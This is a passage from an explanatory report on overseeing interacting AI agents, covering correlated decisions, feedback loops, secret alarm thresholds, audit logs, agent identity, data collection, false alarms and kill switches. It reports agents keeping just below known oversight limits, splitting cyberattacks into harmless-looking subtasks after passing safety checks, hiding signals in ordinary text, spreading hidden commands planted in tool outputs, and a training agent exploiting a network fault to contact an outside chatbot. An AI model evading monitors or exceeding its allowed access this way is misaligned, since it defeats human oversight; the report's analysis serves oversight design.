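The usual measure of concentration is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squared market shares. If one model has 80% of a market and two others have 10% each, the index is 0.64 + 0.01 + 0.01, or 0.66. For four models with equal shares, it would be 0.25.

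Kohli uses the index to estimate how many independent decision-makers a group of agents is equivalent to. For N agents, the formula is N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)ρ), where ρ is now the average correlation between the agents' views. At the current concentration of consumer chatbots, which is also 0.66, the estimate is about 2.0, however many clients the agents serve. Spreading the clients evenly over a very large number of providers would raise it only to 3.5, because models from different companies also tend to agree. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) cites a similar result from a prediction market, where ten AI forecasters were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones.

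In Kohli's simulation of AI wealth managers, market-wide selling came from automatic rules that cut risk at the same moment, not from concentration. Agents with similar views did crowd into the same shares, but they mostly moved money from one share to another. Varying the settings of the rules, spreading trades over several days and adding a limit on agents' trading together reduced extreme selling by 63%. Diversifying the providers changed it by only 0.2%.

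Kohli also built a warning index from agents' total trading, public returns and an estimate of how far trades move prices. In simulated economies held back for testing, the index explained 56% of the variation in extreme selling in the next period, while concentration explained none. This is one independent researcher's model, and nobody has tried the index on a real market, but the weak effect of diversifying providers fits what Ross and colleagues found.

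Concentration among model providers still matters when something goes wrong with a model. Kohli estimates that a compromised provider would do about 5.7 times as much damage in a concentrated market as in a diversified one. Even a routine update could move a market. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) had AI agents choose products in a mock online shop. Claude Sonnet 4 picked one fitness watch 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash picked it about 25% of the time. When Gemini 2.5 Flash moved from its preview version to the official release, sales shifted between products, and the model went from favoring the bottom row of the page to favoring the top row.

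Those models are now old, but the arithmetic applies to any model. Suppose a provider handles 53% of agents' orders, and an update raises the rate at which its agent picks a certain watch from 25% to 45%. The watch's share of all agents' orders rises by 10.6 percentage points overnight. The seller's pricing agent would detect only a surge in demand and might raise the price.

### Loops of mutual reaction

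Agents form a loop when they change something that they then react to. An overseer can measure the loop's gain, which is the size of one round of reaction divided by the size of the round before. A disturbance dies out if the gain stays below one, but if the gain stays above one, it grows until something stops it. The two booksellers on Amazon had a gain of 1.2684, which anyone who recorded their prices for a few days could have calculated without knowing either seller's pricing rule.

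### Groups with abilities that no member has

A group of agents may be able to do something that no member can do alone. Tomašev and colleagues describe an agent that assigns parts of a financial analysis to three others: one finds the company filings, one extracts the figures and one runs the calculations. Dividing work this way can also be dangerous, and Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz point to research in which agents that had passed as safe carried out cyberattacks by splitting them into subtasks that each looked harmless.

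Tomašev and colleagues worry that such a network could come to match humans at most kinds of task before anyone noticed. They would look for it with an interaction graph, in which each agent is a point and each message, task or payment is a line between two points. Software would search the graph for groups whose members interact heavily, and mostly with one another, over time. They call such a group an "intelligence core".

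If 30 agents from 12 deployers send 90% of their messages to one another for two months, they might be an intelligence core, or they might be the agents of a car maker and its suppliers. An overseer can use the message graph only to decide where to look. To find out whether the group has an ability that its members lack, someone has to give the same task to the group and to each member alone, which requires the deployers' cooperation. Deployers also copy, delete and restart agents, so the set of agents in the graph keeps changing.

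A group can gain an ability without having a shared purpose. The philosopher Christian List, in an interview with Franklin and Rachman (2026), *Q&A*, says that a group counts as an agent only if it represents its environment, has goals and can act on them. A crowd in a public square is not organised in this way. But List also describes a study of multiple-choice exams in which the class's most common answers scored much higher than the average student's. An overseer should therefore test for abilities without waiting for signs of a common goal.

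This measure is the most speculative of the four, because Tomašev and colleagues describe a future network and report no intelligence core in a real one.

### When every agent switches supplier

Reid and colleagues give an example where several of these measures are useful. A market such as household energy has a few large suppliers and many customers whose agents look for the best deal. One supplier cuts its price slightly, and large numbers of agents switch to it. The surge leads the supplier to raise its price, so the agents all move to the next-cheapest supplier, which then raises its price too. Every household's log shows a sensible saving, while the suppliers have to buy and sell energy at short notice for customers who may leave within days.

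The report gives no figures, so these are invented. Suppose a million households use agents, and on an ordinary day 1,000 of them switch. If the households decided independently, the standard deviation of the daily count would be about 32, and an alarm set at 1,100 switches would almost never go off by chance. But a correlation of just 0.001 between households would raise the standard deviation to about 1,000, and the alarm would go off often. The overseer has to set the alarm level from past records, because the usual formula for independent choices greatly understates the variation.

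What an overseer measures matters more than the level. Many switches may only mean that a supplier has made a good offer, which is how competition should work. The warning sign is a reversal, in which customers rush to one supplier and then rush away in greater numbers.

| Day | Event | Switches | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Supplier B cuts its price by 1% | 40,000 to B | – |
| 4 | B has raised its price | 60,000 from B to C | 1.5 |
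| 7 | C has raised its price | 90,000 from C to D | 1.5 |

Suppose there were only four days last year when more than 20,000 households, or 2%, switched. The overseer could start a review whenever daily switches pass 20,000, and raise an alarm if a second, larger wave reverses the first within a week. The review would begin on day 1 and the alarm would go off on day 4, after 100,000 switches. The overseer could be more certain after a third wave, but by then another 90,000 households would have switched. If the waves kept growing by the same factor, one would be large enough to include all million households by about day 25.

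If busy days were independent, two would fall within the same week by chance about once every three years, and not all of those pairs would involve a reversal. But real busy days cluster, for example when wholesale prices jump and every supplier changes its tariff. The overseer should therefore compare the switching with changes in the suppliers' costs before treating a wave as a loop.

### Should the alarm level be secret?

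If deployers know the limit is 20,000, their agents can stop at 19,000. Tomašev and colleagues expect advanced agents to keep just below any fixed limit. They want the measures to change over time and the exact triggers to stay hidden from participants, as in a financial audit. Reid and colleagues also recommend opaque triggers for limits on shared resources.

Staying under a known limit can be harmless. If agents spread 60,000 switches over four days to avoid an alarm, the suppliers get the time they need. Staying under a limit does more harm with prices, because sellers who learn that an overseer investigates margins 10% above the competitive level can settle at 9% and keep most of the gain.

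*When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (He, 2026) simulates this kind of behaviour. Compared with a vague rule, a rule that firms could read precisely raised the share operating just inside the legal limit from 36.7% to 41.1%, and a measure of consumer harm from 0.175 to 0.202. Combining random variation in audits with a check on actual harm lowered the harm measure to 0.177. Most of the improvement came from the check on harm. In a smaller set of runs, harm was 0.177 with both features, 0.179 without the random variation and 0.197 without the check. The firms and their payoffs are invented, but the result suggests that measuring harm is a stronger safeguard than unpredictability.

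Secrecy also creates a legal problem, because people cannot obey or challenge a rule they are not allowed to know. The Netherlands used a system called SyRI, which combined personal data to predict who might commit benefit or tax fraud. In 2020 The Hague District Court held that the law behind it violated the right to private life (*SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*). One of the court's main reasons was the system's opacity, as the risk model and its indicators were not public (IAPP, *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment*). The government had argued for keeping the model hidden, but Human Rights Watch (2020) reports that the court was not persuaded and that people under suspicion found it nearly impossible to challenge decisions without this information.

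SyRI is a less relevant precedent for an overseer that counts switches, because it singled out individuals and the overseer starts with totals. A company's pricing agent also has a weaker claim to privacy than a benefit claimant. The precedent becomes more relevant once an alarm leads to action against a particular deployer.

Secret alarm levels may not stay secret. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) quotes earlier research warning that outsiders can often learn a hidden rule from its results. If a deployer could see whether it had set off an alarm, it could halve the range of possible levels with each attempt. Ten attempts would locate a fixed level between 0% and 10% to within about 0.01 percentage points.

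An overseer could also use secrecy to hide its own mistakes or favours. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful interests, or the agents, could capture the central bodies that their scheme needs. Hidden triggers would make such capture harder to spot. Cofone and Strandburg (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* that nobody should accept a decision-maker's fear of gaming at face value. They propose giving different audiences different amounts of information. Error rates, for example, can be public because they reveal mistakes without helping anyone game the system.

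He would allow randomness in deciding whom to inspect but not "hidden substantive law", and would give firms notice, reasons and a right of review. For energy switching, the overseer could publish the measure, the harm it is meant to prevent and the number of false alarms. Each month it could pick the exact level that triggers a review at random from a published range, such as 1% to 3%, show it to an independent auditor and disclose it afterwards. Any penalty would depend on a rule that the deployer could have read beforehand.

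## What data would an overseer need, and how could it get them?

An alarm on energy switching needs little more than a daily count of switches. An overseer needs more detail to find out who caused a harm, because agents hand tasks to one another and each company records only its own part.

Suppose a bakery tells its agent to replace a broken oven by Monday. The agent passes the job to an equipment dealer's agent, which asks a haulier's agent to arrange delivery. The haulier's agent reserves ten loading slots at a busy warehouse to be sure of getting one, then cancels the other nine an hour beforehand. If many hauliers' agents do this, the warehouse looks fully booked while most of its loading bays stand empty.

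To rebuild the chain, an investigator needs six facts about each step.

| Field | In the haulier's record | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identifier | Agent H9, run by the haulier | The warehouse can't tell whether one agent made ten bookings or ten agents made one each |
| Principal | The bakery, at the start of the chain | Nobody can check whether the bakery authorised the bookings |
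| Counterparty | The warehouse's booking system | The investigator doesn't know whose records to ask for next |
| Parent task | Task 2, from the dealer's agent | The chain stops at the haulier |
| Time | 09:01:15 | The investigator can't tell whether the agent booked before or after its rivals |
| Action | Reserved ten slots | The record shows that two parties were in contact but not what they did |

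A log can easily omit the parent task that led to an agent's action. *Auditable Agents* (2026) gives the example of agent A handing a task to agent B, which calls an outside tool that returns sensitive data. The log records B's call but not that A started the task. The paper proposes scoring a log by the share of actions for which an investigator can recover the whole chain.

Matching records by time doesn't reliably show which job an action belonged to. If the haulier's agent receives jobs from two dealers in the same second and then makes ten bookings, the times fit either job. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) proves more generally that audit logs and traces of cause and effect cannot always show which delegated task an action belonged to. It proposes a gateway that labels each tool call with its task as the agent makes the call.

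The companies would also have to pass task numbers to one another, as brokers do for the Consolidated Audit Trail. *AI Identity* (2026) finds no standard that makes three organisations' logs consistent or even compatible in format, and no protocol in use that can prove which person authorised an action three or four steps along a chain. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* gives the job of keeping records coherent to whoever runs the layer that coordinates the agents. The oven example has no such layer, because each company runs one agent and knows only its neighbours.

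Many companies can't trace agents' actions to a human sponsor even within their own systems. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) cites a survey in which only 28% of organisations could do so across all their environments. If three companies were chosen at random to form a chain, all three would have that ability in only about 2% of cases.

### Identifiers, logs and signatures

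*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, 2024) sets out the basic proposals, which are three measures for companies that run agents on behalf of users: agent identifiers, real-time monitoring to flag suspicious actions, and activity logs for later investigation. The paper focuses on these companies because they can usually see all of an agent's inputs and outputs. It also warns that monitoring one system at a time might miss harmful feedback between groups of agents.

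*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) divides identity into separate parts. "Identity binding" links an agent to a legally recognised person or company, though the link doesn't have to be public. "Certification" supports claims about the agent, such as which tools it can use. An "agent ID" holds this information for one running copy, since two copies of the same agent can have different users, tools and histories. Reid and colleagues also treat an ID for each copy as a foundational control, along with a log of the whole chain of execution.

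Logs are poor evidence if their owner can secretly rewrite them. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) describes a common safeguard. Each entry includes a hash, a short code computed from the contents of the previous entry, and the organisation signs each entry with a secret key. If the haulier later changes "ten slots" to "one slot", the entry no longer matches the hash in the next one, and checking software will detect the change. The software will also detect if an entry is removed from the middle of the log.

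Someone could still delete the newest entries and leave a shorter chain that looks valid, and the haulier could use its own key to rebuild the log from any point. If the haulier gave an outsider the latest hash every hour, the outsider could detect changes to entries made before the last deposit, but not to later ones. A signature also can't show that an entry was true when the haulier wrote it.

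### How websites recognise agents in 2026

The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, is working on a method called Web Bot Auth. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, describe the September draft, which works as follows:

1. The agent's operator creates two matching keys. It keeps one private and publishes the other at a web address.
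2. The agent signs each request with the private key and includes the web address and an expiry time.
3. The website fetches the public key from that address and checks the signature.
4. If the signature is valid, the website can recognise later requests from the same operator and decide whether to allow, limit or block them.

A valid signature proves only that someone with a key published at that address signed the request. It doesn't show who runs the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request.

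Of the 30 agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. Twenty-one had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they were AI, and six were set up to look like ordinary human visitors. Meta began signing some requests from its Muse agent around 12 October 2026, but few carried a signature by the end of the month, according to *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026).

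Much of the checking happens at intermediaries such as Cloudflare, which protects websites from unwanted traffic. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* describes "signed agents", which act for individual users and send requests signed by their hosting platform. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) found that websites treat agents differently mainly by refusing them, and that a few intermediaries enforce the refusals for many sites. A large company can prove its identity by using internet addresses it owns, but this is expensive for a small one. Signatures would let both identify themselves.

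A signature on a Muse request would identify Meta as the operator but not the user who sent the agent. In November, Cloudflare introduced a "hashed user ID", a code that lets a website act against one account without blocking everyone else who uses the same agent (Rijo, 2026, *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*). If the code stayed the same on every website, an overseer could tell two hundred customers from one customer with two hundred agents, but advertisers could also use it to track people across the web. Cloudflare also announced a coalition to take agent identity to standards bodies but did not name the members.

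### Why identity fails in the open

A key identifies an agent less reliably than a number plate identifies a car, because anyone on the open web can publish a key at a new address, while drivers can't issue their own plates. Meunier and Major's draft is meant for honest operators who want websites to recognise them, so it includes nothing to stop an agent from abandoning one address and setting up another. Signing is also optional.

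When people run agents on their own machines, no outside company attaches an identifier or keeps a log. Chan suggested that cloud companies could investigate unusually heavy use of computing power, and that banks and tool providers could require a signature before dealing with an agent. A bank can do this because it already checks its customers' identities, but a shop that turned away unsigned visitors would also lose many human customers.

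Withdrawing an identifier can take time to have an effect, because websites store copies of public keys instead of fetching them for every request. If a thief steals a private key and the operator withdraws the matching public key, a website may keep accepting the thief's requests until it updates its copy. The draft recommends that signatures last no more than 24 hours. The simplest signatures cover only the website's name, so anyone who copies a signed request can use its signature on other pages of that site until it expires.

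One owner can also pose as many different owners. Moltbook's 1.5 million agents had only about 17,000 owners, an average of 88 agents each. The security company Wiz, which found the owners in the site's exposed database, explains in *Hacking Moltbook* that anyone could register millions of agents with a simple program because the site did not limit the rate of registration. The site also had no way to check that an "agent" was an AI model, so people could post as agents themselves.

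Even a registered name was weak evidence of who had written a post, because the database exposed every agent's access token, which would have let an intruder post as any of them. Moltbook secured the database within hours of Wiz's warning.

The number of owners therefore matters more to an overseer than the number of agents. If 88 agents with one owner all switch energy supplier, that may be a single decision. Chan, Wei and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary could record who owns each agent and disclose this when necessary, as internet providers do in criminal investigations. An overseer could ask the intermediary how many owners were behind a surge without learning their names. But the answer would cover only agents whose owners had registered, and a determined owner could register through several companies.

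*Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out that an ordinary script can use a verified agent's identity, so the identity doesn't prove that an AI model is acting. This matters less to an overseer that looks for harmful patterns. The two sellers that pushed a textbook's price to $23.7 million used fixed rules rather than an AI model, but an overseer would still have wanted to find them.

### Four ways to collect the data

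| Method | Best use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Central store: deployers send every record to one place | Rebuilding chains and finding patterns that nobody expected | One breach exposes everyone |
| Queries on request: deployers keep their records and answer questions | Investigating a known incident | The overseer must know whom to ask, and the records must still exist |
| Aggregates: deployers calculate totals and send only those | Watching for a pattern that the overseer has already defined | Totals don't identify who caused the pattern |
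| Observation from outside: the overseer studies public traces | Checking on deployers that don't cooperate | Most activity leaves no public trace |

The cost of a central store depends on how much each record contains. If the six fields take up 500 bytes, 100 million interactions a day would produce 50 gigabytes, which is cheap to store. Adding 200 kilobytes of messages and reasoning to each record would raise the daily total to 20 terabytes. In *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) warn that logging every model call, reasoning step and tool use would be impractically expensive for a bank. They recommend keeping less detail and concentrating on high-risk uses.

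Collecting full messages would also make a breach much worse. Moltbook's database stored 4,060 private conversations between agents without encryption, and some included passwords for other companies' services. A central store covering many deployers would be a far more valuable target.

If an overseer requests records only when it needs them, each company can keep its own data. A small shared index, like the one for drone flights, could have linked OpenAI's and Hugging Face's records through the account that appeared in both, without either company handing over its whole log. This works only if companies keep their records long enough. Anthropic took 72 days to discover the false police tip, so a log deleted after 30 days would already have been gone.

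Aggregates can reveal even less. Suppose three companies run the agents that switch households' energy suppliers, and the overseer wants only the total for the day. The true figures are 12,000, 9,000 and 19,000. Each pair of companies secretly agrees on a random number, which one adds to its figure and the other subtracts:

| Company | True figure | Adjustments | Figure sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12,000 | +7,000 (with B), +5,000 (with C) | 24,000 |
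| B | 9,000 | −7,000 (with A), +3,000 (with C) | 5,000 |
| C | 19,000 | −5,000 (with A), −3,000 (with B) | 11,000 |
| Total | 40,000 | 0 | 40,000 |

The adjustments cancel out, so the overseer gets the correct total without learning any company's figure. Real systems draw the random numbers from a much larger range so that the figures sent reveal nothing about the originals. The method, called secure aggregation, still relies on honest reports. If company C left out half its switches, the overseer would have no underlying records to check.

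The companies would also have to count the same things. Several AI companies already publish totals showing how people use their products, and Stein tried to compare them. Computing and mathematical work made up 58% of tokens (the pieces of text that models process) on OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many models, but 30.4% of queries on Perplexity's Comet browser. The gap could reflect a real difference between the users, or just the different units.

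### Looking from outside

An overseer can learn some things without any company's cooperation. Stein's March 2026 study of 177,436 agent tools is the largest example. He searched the code-sharing site GitHub and a public directory for servers that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol, and found 73,338 candidates. Removing duplicates, unpopular entries and pages that were not servers left 19,388 servers.

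An AI model then sorted the tools into those that read information, those that analyse it and those that change something, for example by sending an email or editing a file. Human experts who sorted samples of the tools agreed with the model 81% of the time. Monthly download figures were available for 3,854 of the servers.

Tools that change something rose from 27% to 65% of downloads but made up only 36% of published tools, so the rise reflects which tools people chose to install. Much of it came from general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer. The number of servers that could handle payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

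The download figures don't show whether an agent ever used a tool, and they leave out private tools and many that run on remote servers. Stein also had to assume that each installation of a server meant one use of every tool on it. The method becomes less informative as general-purpose tools become more common, because a payment tool has an obvious purpose, but an agent can use a browser to buy a printer or submit a police tip. Stein expects the method to stop working if agents build their own tools as they need them.

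Researchers can also examine the web directly. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026) sent AI agents to test websites and recorded the technical "fingerprints" they left, which a website could use to recognise agents that don't identify themselves. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* checked whether websites show agents different content from what people see. Its method found 97% of the planted changes, and one computer could check the 10,000 most popular sites in about two hours. An overseer could use similar test visits to find out whether a comparison tool consistently favoured one shop, without seeing anyone's logs.

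The methods work best together. Aggregates are enough for routine monitoring, and the overseer can follow up with a query when a total looks wrong. Test visits can check some of what deployers report. A central store of every interaction would help most when the overseer doesn't know what pattern to look for, but that benefit is a weak reason to accept its risks before anyone has tried the alternatives.

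### A hundred thousand false alarms

More data won't help if the overseer can't tell which alarms matter. Suppose agents have 100 million interactions a day and ten of them are harmful. A detector catches 99% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest:

- True alarms: 10 × 0.99 = 9.9
- False alarms: 99,999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 100,000

Only about one alarm in 10,000 is real. If each alarm takes five minutes to review, the overseer needs more than 1,000 full-time reviewers to find ten harmful interactions, and tired reviewers will miss some. Srikumar and Nguyen cite computer security teams, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and 71% of staff report burnout.

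The detector would need a false-alarm rate of about one in ten million for half its alarms to be real. Using a second detector to check the first one's alarms is more realistic. If the second were as accurate as the first and made unrelated mistakes, about 100 false alarms would remain, and the two together would still catch 9.8 of the ten harmful interactions on average. But two detectors often make the same mistakes, especially if they rely on the same model. If the second repeated half of the first one's false alarms, 50,000 would remain.

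Checking in stages saves money. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic cut the extra computing cost of one of its safety filters from 23% to about 1% by running a light check on all traffic and an expensive one only on what the light check flagged. They also recommend sampling, as network engineers do when they record one data packet in every thousand. Sampling at that rate would be nearly useless for the ten harmful interactions, since the overseer would see one about every 100 days. It would work well for the energy example, where the sample would contain about one switch on an ordinary day and about 60 on the day that 60,000 households left a supplier.

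An overseer can also reduce false alarms by running fewer tests. If it runs one test a day on each of 10,000 markets, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% produces ten false alarms a day, which a small team could handle. Testing markets also suits an overseer's mandate better than judging each interaction.

### Objections to handing over the data

An agent's records can reveal a person's health, debts and relationships. Chan warned that whoever collects them could use them for surveillance or sell them. Identifiers could also shut out agents from unapproved companies and leave users with worse agents. He suggested limiting collection to high-stakes areas such as finance and law, and recording that an agent used a tool without recording what it sent or received.

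ATI's design partly does this by storing a hash of the data that an agent sends to a tool. An investigator who later obtains the data can check it against the hash. But a hash doesn't hide data that is easy to guess. If the data is a price below $700, there are only about 70,000 possible values in cents, and a computer can try them all almost instantly. The deployer can prevent this by adding a secret random number to the data before calculating the hash and revealing the number only to someone entitled to check the record.

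Logs could also reveal company secrets, such as a firm's suppliers, its discounts and the most its agent may pay. If the printer seller had known about the buyer's $700 limit, its agent would have had little reason to settle for $680. An overseer usually doesn't need such details until it investigates a particular harm, and it can keep one company's records from another. Companies would have less reason to trust that protection if the overseer competed with them.

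Competition law is a harder obstacle, because rivals that share current prices to detect collusion could make collusion easier. Until 2023, US guidance for health care offered some protection for exchanges of price and cost data. To qualify, a third party had to collect the data, which had to be more than three months old. At least five providers had to contribute, and none could account for more than 25% of any published figure. The authorities withdrew the guidance partly because they considered it too permissive about sharing information.

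Three-month-old data would be useless against a wave of switching that reverses in three days. But the overseer could receive figures immediately and delay only what it sent back to competitors. The 25% condition would be hard to meet where one company dominates. When Muse places 53% of agents' orders, a published total reveals a great deal about Meta's business.

In *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about a formal exemption for AI companies. Most respondents opposed one but welcomed guidance from regulators. To help an overseer, that guidance would need to specify which figures companies may report, to whom, and what they may receive in return.

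Finally, people may be unable to read what agents send one another. Reid and colleagues note that agents could hide signals in ordinary-looking text, or their messages could gradually drift into a form that people can't follow. They also caution that some oversight methods depend on features of current models that may not last.

An overseer doesn't need to read the agents' messages to collect the six fields. The gateway in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* reconstructs a chain without inspecting message contents. Even if the dealer's and haulier's agents used a private code that the overseer couldn't read, the warehouse would still have a record of ten bookings and nine cancellations. The overseer could measure the harm and trace the companies involved, although it might not be able to establish whether the agents had planned it.

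## What should an overseer be able to stop?

With the right records, an overseer could trace the hauliers whose agents made a warehouse look fully booked, but that wouldn't free the loading slots. Someone would have to act while the agents were still running. Marketplaces, payment networks and model providers can already take most of the steps below against their own customers. An overseer would need legal authority to make them do so.

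| Power | Who could carry it out today | Authority an overseer would need |
|---|---|---|
| Warn deployers or the public | Anyone with evidence | None to speak, but some protection against defamation claims |
| Demand information | Whoever holds the records | A law with subpoena powers, or a contract that all participants have signed |
| Slow activity | Marketplaces, model providers and payment networks, each on its own service | A law or contract that sets the limits in advance |
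| Suspend one agent or identifier | The deployer, its model provider, its payment network, or websites that block it | The same, with notice and an appeal |
| Withdraw a shared tool | The directory that lists it, or the company that hosts it | Power to order removal, or a court order |
| Halt a marketplace | The marketplace's operator | A specific law, such as those that cover stock exchanges |
| Reverse transactions | Payment networks for card payments, or a marketplace that still holds the money | Rules that both sides accepted beforehand, or a court order |

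Even a warning can do damage. If an overseer announced that an energy supplier was in trouble, a million households' agents might read the notice within seconds and all switch to other suppliers. Telling the supplier and the largest deployers first would be safer. A demand for information is less risky, and should begin with an order to preserve records.

### Slowing, suspending and undoing

Slowing agents down keeps the service available. Reid and colleagues suggest a compulsory delay between an agent's decision and the resulting action, and a "clearance period" in which a principal can cancel a deal. If every switch of energy supplier took three days to take effect, each supplier would see how many customers were joining before it had to buy energy for them. Households would wait three days for a lower price, which is a minor inconvenience. The same delay would ruin a share-trading business,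 and nobody could impose it on the open web.

Whoever suspends an agent has to tell everyone who deals with it. Reid and colleagues describe a buyer who authorises an agent to spend $20,000 on servers, then notices the mistake and lowers the limit to $10,000. The agent checks its limit only at the start of a negotiation lasting several days, so it closes a deal above the new limit. A suspension could fail in the same way unless the agent or its counterparty checks for changes before each important step. Credentials that expire quickly would help, but they are poorly suited to long-running agents. The owner of a suspended agent can also start another under a new name, so a suspension sometimes has to cover the owner too.

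A directory can delist a harmful tool in seconds, but delisting doesn't remove copies that deployers have already installed or instructions that the tool has planted in agents. In an example from Reid and colleagues, an attacker alters a tool on a popular server so that its answers contain hidden commands. Agents pass the answers on, and within hours the commands are running at dozens of organisations that have no dealings with one another. A replacement for the delisted tool might also appear quickly, because coding agents now write many tools. Reid and colleagues cite research in which the share of tool servers with signs of AI authorship rose from 6% to 62% in about a year.

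Halting a marketplace can leave tasks half done. A bakery's agent might have paid for an oven but not yet booked the lorry to deliver it. Reversing the purchase would help the bakery, but in other sales a reversal would hurt a dealer who had already shipped the goods. No reversal can recover private data that an agent has sent to a stranger. Reversing a purchase costs much less during a clearance period, before anyone has shipped anything.

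### When harm doubles every minute

Suppose a harmful instruction starts in one agent, and every affected agent passes it to one new agent each minute. The number of affected agents doubles each minute, reaching 32 after five minutes, 1,024 after ten and more than a million after twenty. Real outbreaks slow down as they run out of targets, but by then most of the harm has happened.

The rate is invented, but ordinary software has spread faster. In its first minute, the Slammer worm of 2003 doubled the number of computers it had infected about every 8.5 seconds. The agents that attacked Hugging Face took more than 17,000 actions in a weekend, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's restructuring. That averages about six a minute over 48 hours, too fast for a human investigator to keep up with, though nothing was spreading between owners.

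OpenAI has since built a central switch for its research systems. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the switch stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It acts on the servers that generate the output, so it works even if a researcher's own program has no stop function. In the example, the number of affected agents would grow by about 50% in that time.

Detection and decision take longer. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, gives the timings of an incident on 20 September. An agent in training exploited a faulty network setting to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but staff took 2.5 hours to stop the job. That agent was not spreading anything. If it had been, at the rate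 in the example, the same delays would have had these results:

| Event | Minutes from the start | Agents affected |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring raises an alarm | 15 | 32,768 |
| A person starts to check | 18 | 262,144 |
| Output stops, if that person orders a halt at once | 18.6 | About 393,000 |
| Output stops after 2.5 hours | More than 150 | Every agent within reach |

Eliminating the 35 seconds would therefore help OpenAI little compared with detecting the problem five minutes earlier or letting the first person on the scene order a halt.

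All of this happened inside one company, which owned the agents, the servers and the monitoring. OpenAI's switch can't stop an agent that runs on another company's model or one that somebody runs at home, and the companies have no shared switch.

### Why one platform's halt achieves so little

Suppose the agents in the example are spread evenly over four platforms and pick their targets at random. If one platform halts from the start, a quarter of the attempts to pass on the instruction fail, and the number of affected agents grows by a factor of 1.75 a minute instead of 2. It reaches about 73,000 after twenty minutes and a million within another five. If three platforms halt, the factor falls to 1.25 and the instruction takes about an hour to reach a million agents, so all four platforms have to halt to stop the spread.

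Reid and colleagues also conclude, without the arithmetic, that no single operator can halt a failure that spreads through shared registries, identity services and marketplaces. They point out that the separate pieces of a response exist. Stock markets have circuit breakers, software registries can restore an earlier version of a package, and computer security teams coordinate their responses to attacks. But nobody has joined these pieces across platforms, and as of August 2026 no standards body had brought the operators together to try.

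They also find it unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it triggered a wide halt. For example, a directory might remove a popular pricing tool on the busiest shopping day of the year because it suspects tampering. If three thousand shops lost sales and the tool turned out to be clean, the directory's terms might protect it from claims by the tool's maker, but the shops may never have agreed to those terms. If the directory had persuaded its competitors to remove the tool too, the maker might accuse them all of an illegal boycott. A legally well-advised operator might therefore wait for more evidence, even while the number of affected agents doubled every minute.

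A law could protect operators that halt a service in good faith and within published limits. ICANN, which coordinates the internet's naming system, offers a modest precedent. A registry can obtain a temporary waiver of its contractual duties to ICANN for steps it takes against a security threat. The waiver does not cover claims by outsiders, so agents' operators would need broader protection.

### An American bill for one developer at a time

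The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, is the most detailed proposal for compulsory halts. A supporter quoted by Rep. Lieu's office says that no law guarantees that the leading developers can shut down their own systems. The bill would require them to maintain that ability. It covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from an AI system that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop.

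The Department of Homeland Security would write the rules and would have to consider steps ranging from slowing a system down, to moving users to a backup or an earlier version, to shutting the system down. Developers would also need to be able to suspend a single account or "use pattern", which could help against agents that all book and cancel in the same way.

After a serious incident, the department could order the developer concerned to act, with fines of up to $20 million a day for disobedience. The developer would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider and 60 days to go to court, but would have to obey in the meantime. If the department didn't answer the developer's request within five days, the order would stand.

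This bill is poorly suited to harm that arises between different owners' agents. One type of incident it covers is conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage, but in the energy example, every household's agent does what its owner wants. If agents built on four developers' models together caused $200 million of damage, or $50 million each, it would be hard to say which developer had passed the threshold. The department could also issue an order only after an incident. Because the order would go to a developer, it would not affect copies of an open model on other people's machines.

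Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict or withdraw it, and can fine the provider for refusing, but these powers also apply to a single provider's model.

### What the companies have offered since August

AI companies have made several joint or public commitments since Reid and colleagues' report. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes one of them, a set of voluntary safety commitments that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September. Amazon and Microsoft, which run two of the largest cloud businesses, did not sign, and neither did the independent directories where agents find tools. A halt that left them out would be like the four-platform example with some platforms still running.

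In September, OpenAI also promised to develop voluntary standards with other leading developers, with or without government support. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, from October, calls on governments to make developers, hosting services, deployers and users secure the systems they control. That would prevent some incidents, but it leaves each party in charge of its own systems. Another OpenAI proposal, summarised in *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), covers when developers should pause before building stronger models, not how to stop agents already in use.

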